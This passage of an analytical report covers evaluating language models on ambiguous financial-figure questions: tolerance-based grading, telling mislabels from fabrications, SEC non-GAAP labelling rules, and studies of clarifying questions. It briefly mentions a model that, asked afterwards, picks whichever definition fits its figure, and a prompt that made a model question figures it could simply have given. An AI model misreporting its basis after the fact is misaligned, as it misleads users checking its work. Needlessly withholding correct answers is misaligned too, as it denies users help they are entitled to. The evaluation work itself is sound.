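2. Compute a reference answer for each reading and store the definition with it.
3. Compare each answer with every reference, using a tolerance small enough to keep the readings apart.
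4. Check whether the answer's label fits the reading that its figure matches.
5. Search the source for figures that match no reading, including other years, business segments and restated versions.
6. Test for slips of unit, sign and period, and redo any arithmetic the answer shows.
7. Call the remaining figures untraced, and call them fabricated only if the search was thorough.

Suppose a user asks, "What was Harrow Tools' operating profit in 2025?" Harrow's fiscal year ends on June 30, so "2025" could mean the fiscal or the calendar year. The evaluator also allows "operating profit" to mean GAAP profit, the company's adjusted profit or, for the fiscal year, profit that excludes only restructuring costs. The calendar-year figures were made up for this example.

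| Reading | Operating profit | Accepted range at 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, GAAP (the usual reference) | $60 million | $59.4 million to $60.6 million |
| Fiscal 2025, before restructuring costs | $68 million | $67.3 million to $68.7 million |
| Fiscal 2025, adjusted | $80 million | $79.2 million to $80.8 million |
| Calendar 2025, GAAP | $54 million | $53.5 million to $54.5 million |
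| Calendar 2025, adjusted | $75 million | $74.3 million to $75.8 million |

The two closest readings are $75 million and $80 million. Their ranges don't overlap if the tolerance is below about 3.2%, so 1% is safe but 5% is too wide. Five models now answer the question.

| Answer | What the figure matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "$80 million before stock-based pay and restructuring, for the year to June 2025" | Fiscal 2025, adjusted | Correct under another reading |
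| "$75 million" | Calendar 2025, adjusted | Silent reading |
| "$54 million for the year to June 2025" | Calendar 2025, GAAP | Mislabel |
| "$47 million in 2025" | Fiscal 2024, GAAP | Mislabel, probably from a period slip |
| "$93 million" | Nothing | Untraced |

Of the five answers, the first has no fault, the second needs a label, the third and fourth are false statements about real figures, and only the fifth could be a fabrication. Grading against a single answer of $60 million would mark all five wrong, and many benchmarks would count them all as hallucinations.

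The $47 million figure shows why the source search comes after the comparison with the readings. Fiscal 2024 ended in June 2024, so no competent reader could take "2025" to mean that year, and the figure doesn't belong on the list of readings. But it appears in the previous year's column of Harrow's accounts, so it is much more likely to be a copying error than an invention.

Tests for unit and sign are mostly mechanical. "$60 billion" would fail every comparison until the checker divided it by 1,000. Kim and Huang told their AI grader that "$1.5 billion" and "1,500 million" are the same, and that parentheses or a word such as "loss" can mark a negative number. They reviewed all 524 answers that the grader had marked wrong in their runs with database access and found that 13 were right. Signs, rounding and replies with several number formats caused most of these grading errors. They didn't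 review the answers marked right, so the number of wrong answers among them is unknown.

### When an untraced figure counts as a fabrication

The $93 million didn't turn up in a search of Harrow's income statement, but that statement is a small part of what the company publishes. A thorough search would also cover Harrow's press releases, reconciliation tables, segment notes and later restatements, as well as the data services the model could have used. Any match should also be the right kind of quantity, because a long annual report probably contains the number 93 somewhere, and a count of 93 stores wouldn't explain a profit of $93 million.

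A log of what the model retrieved is better evidence than any search. One of Kim and Huang's questions specified the revenue forecast for the first quarter of fiscal 2022 that Domo, a software company, had announced in March 2021. The low end of that forecast was $56.5 million, but a common wrong answer was $60 million. The database filed forecasts by announcement date, and the logs showed that the agents had searched by the quarter the forecast covered, so they received a later forecast.

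Kim and Huang used logs like these to assign a cause to all 46 errors by their most accurate agent. Of these, 38 involved the wrong period or data series, one was a sign error, and seven had other causes, such as using a quarterly value instead of a year-to-date one. The case for fabrication is much stronger if a log shows that no tool returned the figure and no calculation produced it.

### Reporting the categories separately

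An evaluator should report silent readings, mislabels, slips and untraced figures as separate rates, because each needs a different fix. Adding a label would correct a silent reading but not an invented number. Answers that are correct under another reading and state that reading should have their own category and shouldn't count as errors.

Some financial evaluations already partly separate fabrication from mismatch. *FinSAgent* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about SEC filings, assigns each wrong answer one main cause, with different classes for fabricated numbers, wrong fiscal periods and misidentified metrics. However, its wider hallucination class, the most common across the systems it compares, also covers information that the retrieved evidence doesn't support. A real adjusted figure could therefore be classed as a hallucination if the system had retrieved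 only the GAAP accounts.

Computing every reading may take too much computation for a large benchmark. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) proposes reporting a range instead, which takes less. Suppose a model matches the answer key on 56 of 70 clear questions and 12 of 30 ambiguous ones, for a score of 68%. Its other 18 answers to the ambiguous questions might all be correct under another reading, so its true score is between 68% and 86%.

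If an evaluator knows that 30 of the 100 questions are ambiguous but not which ones, the range of possible scores is much wider. Up to 30 of the 32 answers marked wrong could be correct, so the true score could be anywhere from 68% to 98%. Sorting the questions into clear and ambiguous is therefore useful even if nobody works out the alternative answers.

### How often an invented figure matches by chance

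Accepting more readings also makes an invented figure more likely to look real. The simple calculation below estimates this risk. It is this report's own, not taken from any of the studies.

Suppose a model invents a figure between half and double the true value, and the guess is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so it is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. The width of the range on this scale is ln 2 − ln ½ = ln 4, or about 1.386.

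With a tolerance of t, a reading with value v accepts anything from v(1 − t) to v(1 + t). On the logarithmic scale, the width of that interval is ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)), whatever the value of v. If n readings have intervals that lie inside the range and don't overlap, the chance that the guess matches one of them is:

P = n × ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)) ÷ ln 4

At 1% tolerance, each interval is 0.0200 wide, so the chance with five readings is 5 × 0.0200 ÷ 1.386, or about 7%. At 5% tolerance, each interval is 0.1001 wide, and the chance is about 36%.

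| Readings | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 36.1% |
| 12 | 17.3% | 86.6% |

The last row shows what could happen with a question about return on equity, which can have twelve readings. Some of the twelve would probably overlap, so the chance of a match would be lower than the row shows. Harrow's five readings already overlap at 5% tolerance, which reduces the chance from 36% to 33%.

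The result also depends on how models invent figures. If guesses ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, only 2% would match one of five readings at 1% tolerance, and 11% at 5%. If guesses clustered near the true value, where the other readings also tend to be, the chance of a match would be higher than in the table.

One of the five readings is normally the reference answer, so a figure that matches it is marked correct. Of the invented figures marked wrong, about 6% would match one of the other four readings at 1% tolerance, and 31% would at 5%. An evaluator can use these rates to correct a count of mismatches. Suppose 80 of 200 wrong answers match an alternative reading, and every wrong answer is either a real mismatch or invented. About 26 of the 80 would be real mismatches at 5% tolerance, and about 73 would be at 1%.

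Listing the readings in advance keeps n from growing. If a sixth model had answered "$72 million", a checker could have explained it by adding back only Harrow's stock-based pay. That may be what the model did, but the checker could have tried many other combinations. Adding, subtracting or ignoring each of Harrow's two charges gives nine possible profit figures between $40 million and $80 million. At 5% tolerance, these figures would match 51% of invented figures. A match that someone finds only after seeing the answer, like the one for Bing's 5.9% operating margin, should therefore go in a separate category.

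Asking the model for its basis and period reduces the risk further, because the figure then has to match the one reading stated in the answer. This lowers the chance of a coincidental match from 7% to 1.4% at 1% tolerance and from 36% to 7% at 5%. The request should be part of the original question, because a model asked to explain its figure afterwards can pick whichever definition fits.

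## How companies and models state the definition behind a figure

Since 2003, SEC rules have required US companies to explain their adjusted figures. Without an explanation, a reader who sees "operating profit of $80 million" can't tell what the company left out. An unlabeled figure from a chatbot has the same problem, and most of what the rules require would also work in a model's answer.

### What the SEC requires of companies

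The SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* introduced Regulation G, which requires a company that publicly releases material information containing a non-GAAP measure to also give the most directly comparable GAAP figure and reconcile the two. The company must not present the measure in a way that misleads, even by omission.

Harrow Tools, the invented company, would start from its GAAP operating profit of $60 million, add back $12 million of stock-based pay and $8 million of restructuring costs, and get $80 million. Gap did the same for its own figures in the release that Bing summarized. A reconciliation like this is more useful than a label because readers can undo any adjustment they disagree with. Someone who thinks stock-based pay is a normal cost of running Harrow can add back only the restructuring costs and use $68 million.

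A second rule, Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, requires companies to present the GAAP figure with "equal or greater prominence" in documents they file with the SEC, a requirement that also applies to earnings releases. According to the SEC's staff, a company breaks this rule if, for example, it puts the adjusted figure before the GAAP one, sets it in bold or larger type, or calls it "record performance" without describing the GAAP result just as prominently. Deloitte's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* quotes an SEC comment telling a company that had put EBITDA ahead of its net loss to discuss its GAAP results before adjusted EBITDA.

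The SEC therefore treats the order of the figures as part of the disclosure. In the mutual fund experiments, by contrast, which return a model gave first usually depended on the order of the columns in the data.

### Names that companies may not use

The SEC's staff consider it a violation to present a non-GAAP measure without identifying it as one, or to give it the same name as a GAAP line, such as "gross profit", when the company calculates it differently. The Center for Audit Quality's *The Role of Auditors in Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Performance Indicators* adds that the name can't be "confusingly similar" to the GAAP one.

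By that standard, Harrow could not publish either of the model's earlier $80 million answers. "GAAP operating profit was $80 million" is false, and "Operating profit was $80 million" omits that the figure is adjusted. A grader might reasonably accept the second answer from a model that used an adjusted definition without stating it, but the SEC's staff would not accept it from the company.

EBITDA is an example of a precise name. According to the SEC's staff, "earnings" here means GAAP net income, so a company must calculate EBITDA by adding interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization back to net income. Suppose Harrow also made a $5 million gain on an investment, which doesn't count toward operating profit, and its costs included $25 million of depreciation and amortization.

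| Harrow Tools, fiscal 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Operating profit (GAAP) | 60 |
| Gain on investment | +5 |
| Interest | −8 |
| Taxes | −12 |
| Net income (GAAP) | 45 |
| Add back interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (8 + 12 + 25) | +45 |
| EBITDA | 90 |

A common shortcut is to add depreciation and amortization to operating profit, which gives $85 million. That figure leaves out the investment gain, so Harrow would need to call it something else, such as "adjusted EBITDA". A model that calls this figure "EBITDA" has mislabeled it by the SEC's definition, although many analysts would do the same.

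Free cash flow has no official definition. The SEC's staff warn that the name does not describe the calculation, so a clear description must accompany the figure. Real estate companies can give a shorter explanation for "funds from operations" because the staff accept the 2016 definition from the industry's trade association. Naming that definition is enough to identify the formula. A model could also name the definition behind its figure wherever a standard one exists.

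Some figures mislead even with a label. The SEC's staff say a measure can mislead if it excludes unusual charges but keeps unusual gains from the same period, and that some measures are so misleading that no disclosure would fix them. Bing's 5.9% operating margin for Gap could mislead in the first way if it added back the Yeezy Gap charges but kept the gain on the building. In that case, a model's answer of "5.9%, before impairment charges" would be better than "5.9%, adjusted", but still not good, because the figure would include the gain.

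Regulation G doesn't cover ratios calculated only from GAAP figures, so it doesn't require a company to state which equity figure it used to calculate its return on equity.

Outside the US, many companies follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). For financial years that begin in 2027 or later, a new standard, IFRS 18, requires a note in the accounts that explains the company's own profit measures and reconciles them to the nearest standard figure. A model that reads only the accounts can find that explanation, whereas Nvidia's reconciliation is in a press release.

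### Label, list, ask or decline

A company writes for all its readers at once, so it has to publish both figures. A chatbot usually answers one person, which gives it more options. It can give one figure and state the definition it used, list the figures for several definitions, ask which definition the user wants, or decline to answer.

Yadav and colleagues put these options in order of preference in their mutual fund study:

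1. If the user's circumstances settle the question, answer for those circumstances.
2. Otherwise, state the basis used and name the material alternatives.
3. Ask only when there is no basis for an answer.
4. Decline when the data can't answer the question.

A material difference is one larger than the tolerance. If an investor's records show a Direct plan, the model should give the Direct return. If the model doesn't know the plan, it should give both returns and label each one.

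The same order works for earnings. If a user asks what Gap earned per share in the third quarter of 2022, a good answer would be: "Gap earned $0.77 per diluted share under GAAP in its third fiscal quarter, which ended on October 29, 2022. Its adjusted figure was $0.71, excluding a gain on a building sale and the cost of closing Yeezy Gap."

This answer gives the entity, period and basis of both figures in two sentences. It also follows the SEC's approach by starting with the GAAP figure and explaining the difference. If the user had said they were comparing adjusted earnings across retailers, the model could start with $0.71 and still label it as adjusted.

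The model doesn't need to ask a question here, because both figures are available and easy to tell apart. But if it has only a database record that reads "EPS: 0.71", it should give the number and say that the record doesn't show whether it is adjusted. Calling it GAAP earnings would repeat the mistake many models made with a field named "growth".

Yadav and colleagues saw why the first step matters when they began testing a system meant to choose an interpretation before answering. They stopped after 6 of 148 items because the system assumed a default plan for everyone instead of using the one in each investor's records.

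They also propose that the assistant list the user's own holding first among the alternatives. If the holding is unknown, the assistant should use a fixed order and disclose it, and should never put a plan first because that plan pays the seller more. They did not test this rule or their central recommendation, which is to label every figure with its interpretation. Indian financial firms have a reason to try both, because the country's market regulator holds them responsible for what their AI tools tell customers.

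### OpenAI's guidance for its models

AI developers also publish guidance on how their models should handle unclear requests, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

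In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with the old one. In his summary, a model faced with an ambiguous question should cover all the possibilities if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. Listing the possibilities before asking is close to Yadav and colleagues' order.

The previous version included an idea similar to materiality. In its discussion of AI agents, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a model should consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask questions where appropriate. Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. A wrong assumption about profit is usually less harmful, but the test is still whether a different assumption would change the result.

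Under the new guidance, models should use information about the user from earlier conversations and, as Mowshowitz describes it, work it in silently or naturally where possible. This could make financial answers hard to check. Suppose a user preferred adjusted figures last month, and the model therefore gives an adjusted profit today. The figure may well be the right one, but the user can't check that without a label. The model can apply the preference without mentioning it as long as it still writes "adjusted" next to the number.

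Such guidance describes what a developer wants, and models don't always follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's tests of an earlier version of the spec, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These rates cover the whole spec, so a model could score well overall and still handle ambiguous questions badly.

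Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's Claude constitution, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. For a question about profit, a rule is easier to test, because an evaluator can check whether the answer states which definition of profit it uses.

### Whether models notice ambiguity and ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared how models answer ambiguous questions with whether they can recognize the ambiguity. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, whose annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. Ten models answered the questions and, separately, judged whether each one was ambiguous.

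| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked the user: ambiguous questions | Asked the user: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
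| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The models almost never asked for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it did so slightly more for clear questions than for ambiguous ones, so it wasn't responding to ambiguity.

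Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The evidence for detection is weaker than the first column suggests, because most models also called about half or more of the clear questions ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 distinguished the two kinds of question best, each calling ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. For Qwen2.5-14B the gap was 1.5 points, which is close to guessing.

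GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, even though annotators had written them to have only one reading. Some of AmbigQA's "clear" questions may really be ambiguous, but they can't account for all the false alarms. A model that asked the user whenever it judged a question ambiguous would therefore ask far too often.

The low rates of asking also call for some caution, because Su and Cardie told the models to answer directly, which probably discouraged questions. They used GPT-5-nano to label the replies, and its labels are slightly inconsistent. According to those labels, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, refused none and asked for clarification on 0.3%. At least 99.2% of the replies should then have been plain answers, but GPT-5-nano labeled only 91.7% that way.

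They also didn't measure whether a model stated its assumption or listed several answers, either of which can be better than asking a clarifying question. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) argues that the ambiguity in AmbigQA rarely calls for a clarifying question. The dataset counts a question as ambiguous even when its different answers are parts of one larger answer. For a question about the Italian government in 1922, a model can mention both Mussolini and the Fascists.

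### Documents that make a clear question ambiguous

Finding the right documents doesn't always settle what a user meant. *A Small Model Asks Better* gives the example of a user who asks whether "the language" that descended from Common Brittonic is still spoken. The question seems clear until a search turns up Welsh, Breton and Cornish. A request for "Harrow's adjusted profit" could be ambiguous in the same way if Harrow publishes one adjusted figure in its press release and another for its lenders.

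In Su and Cardie's test, models asked for clarification of ambiguous questions less often when they also received Wikipedia passages, even though documents should sometimes prompt a model to ask. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether it has several.

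The passages did make most models slightly better at judging ambiguity, but also even less likely to ask about it. For nine of the ten models, the gap between how often they flagged ambiguous questions and how often they flagged clear ones widened, mostly because they flagged fewer clear ones.

All ten models are old by now. Yadav and colleagues' mutual fund study included recent ones. When GPT-6.1 Sol had only one vaguely named figure, it asked the user in 43 of 162 answers and flagged the problem without asking in at least 45 more. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in one of 162 answers.

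Even the three older models originally tested in that study did better when they received every candidate figure with a clear label. They flagged the ambiguity or asked about it in 82 of 108 answers to vague questions. A developer who can't change the model may still be able to make its lookup tool return labeled figures.

### A prompt that reduced errors by asking

The other option is to change the prompt. Yadav and colleagues tested a "data-match check", an instruction for a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to state what the question asked for and what each data field measured before answering. They tested it on questions where the data contained only one figure, and its name was vague.

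| Out of 53 answers | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 38 | 9 |
| Appropriate | 12 | 29 |
| Asked the user a question | 1 | 33 |
| Plainly correct | 11 | 0 |

The check prevented most of the wrong answers, but mainly by making the model ask a question instead of answering. The model also stopped giving all 11 of its plainly correct answers, apparently because it questioned figures that it could have given. Even with fully labeled data, where it had no need to ask, it asked in 21 of 53 cases. The extra questions did not reduce its wrong answers there, which went from 8 to 9.

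A model that always asked would have behaved appropriately in 41 of the 53 cases with vague data, compared with 29 for the check. But it would be too annoying to use in practice, because it would also question every user whose data was clear.

Yadav and colleagues weighed these problems by combining the vague and labeled cases, 107 in all, and adding up penalties for wrong answers and unnecessary questions. If an unnecessary question counts half as much as a wrong answer, the check's total penalty is 33, the same as for always asking. If the two count equally, the check's total is 46, compared with 47 for leaving the model as it is.

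Those scores imply that the check left about 20 wrong answers and 26 unnecessary questions, while always asking produced 66 unnecessary questions and no wrong answers. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as an unnecessary question, the check would score 20 + 26 ÷ 4 = 26.5, and always asking would score 66 ÷ 4 = 16.5. The check is the best of the three only when an unnecessary question is between half as bad and about as bad as a wrong answer.

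The test used only one small model and one prompt. The researchers think the check needs another rule that lets the model answer when the data match the question. FinInteract reports a similar result. Forcing GPT-5 to ask questions lowered its score, and a checklist of possible ambiguities seemed to raise it.

### The cost of silence, listing and asking

The data-match test didn't compare asking users which figure they want with listing both figures, which often takes the least effort. For example, suppose 70% of the users who ask for a company's profit want the GAAP figure and 30% want the adjusted one. The model has both figures but no indication of which one a particular user wants.

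The options can be compared by how many seconds of the user's time each one takes. Reading a second labeled figure is assumed to take 3 seconds, and answering a clarifying question 20. If the model gives only the GAAP figure, without a label, 30% of users leave with the wrong number. The expected loss is then 0.3 × M seconds, where M is the time a user loses by having the wrong number.

| Cost of leaving with the wrong figure (M) | GAAP figure only, no label | Both figures, labeled | Question first |
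|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (idle curiosity) | 1.5 | 3 | 20 |
| 1 minute (a quick correction) | 18 | 3 | 20 |
| 1 hour (a report to redo) | 1,080 | 3 | 20 |

In this example, giving a figure without its definition is the best choice only if a wrong figure would waste less than 10 seconds of the user's time. If it would waste more than 67 seconds, asking which definition the user means is better than leaving the definition out. Asking is never better than listing the figure under each definition, because the user can read one more number faster than they can answer a question.

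A single figure with a label falls in between. If the label takes one second to read, and the 30% of readers who wanted the other figure all notice and spend 20 seconds asking for it, the average time spent is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 seconds. This is a good option when the model has only one of the two figures.

The split between readings matters less when a mistake takes longer to fix. If 99% of users wanted the GAAP figure and a mistake took a minute to fix, leaving the definition unstated would lose an average of 0.6 seconds. Listing the readings would take 3 seconds, so it would waste time. But if a mistake took an hour to fix, leaving the definition unstated would lose an average of 36 seconds, 12 times as long as listing would take.

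Asking the user makes more sense as the number of readings grows. At 3 seconds for each extra figure, a list of seven takes 18 seconds and a list of eight takes 21, slightly longer than a question. Return on equity can have twelve readings, so one question covering the year, the type of profit and the equity figure would be quicker than a table. Asking is also the only option when the answer depends on something only the user knows, such as gains they have already made elsewhere in the tax year.

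The example assumes that users always pick the right figure from a list and that models always use the reply to a question correctly. When mistakes have serious consequences, these assumptions matter more than reading time. If one user in 100 picks the wrong figure and loses an hour as a result, listing takes an average of 39 seconds per user, including the lost time, while a question that always works takes 20. But in FinInteract, GPT-4o often failed to give a figure even after the simulated user had replied.

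### Keeping the answer short

A model that lists every possible definition clutters its answer, as the example of twelve readings shows. People who ask for a profit figure want a number, and they may stop reading caveats if every answer has them.

Yadav and colleagues' materiality rule makes most of that detail unnecessary. Return on equity has twelve readings only if the year, the type of profit and the choice of equity figure all affect the result. If a company's fiscal year matches the calendar year and it reports no adjusted profit, only three readings remain, one for each equity figure. One number is enough if equity barely changed during the year, but the answer should name the formula if equity grew quickly.

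The label and the detail can also appear in different places. When a company gives an adjusted figure on an earnings call, Regulation G lets it post the comparable GAAP figure and the reconciliation on its website if it tells listeners where to find them. A voice assistant could similarly say "77 cents a share under GAAP" and show the adjusted figure on the screen.

A model needs both figures to determine whether the difference between them is material enough to mention. If it has found only the GAAP figure, it should still label that figure as GAAP.

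Small differences can also add up. Suppose switching from basic to diluted shares lowers a company's earnings per share by 4%, and switching from reported to adjusted profit lowers them by another 4%. With a tolerance of 5%, neither change is material on its own, but together they lower the figure by almost 8%. A model should compare complete readings, not just one detail at a time.

The right tolerance also depends on what the user plans to do with the number. With the 5% tolerance that Yadav and colleagues used, the gap between the Direct and Regular returns of HDFC Flexi Cap was barely material. Yet across the ten funds they studied, the choice of plan made a difference of Rs 21,800 to Rs 48,300 over three years on an investment of Rs 1 million. A user deciding which plan to buy would need to know that, even if someone comparing funds in general might not.
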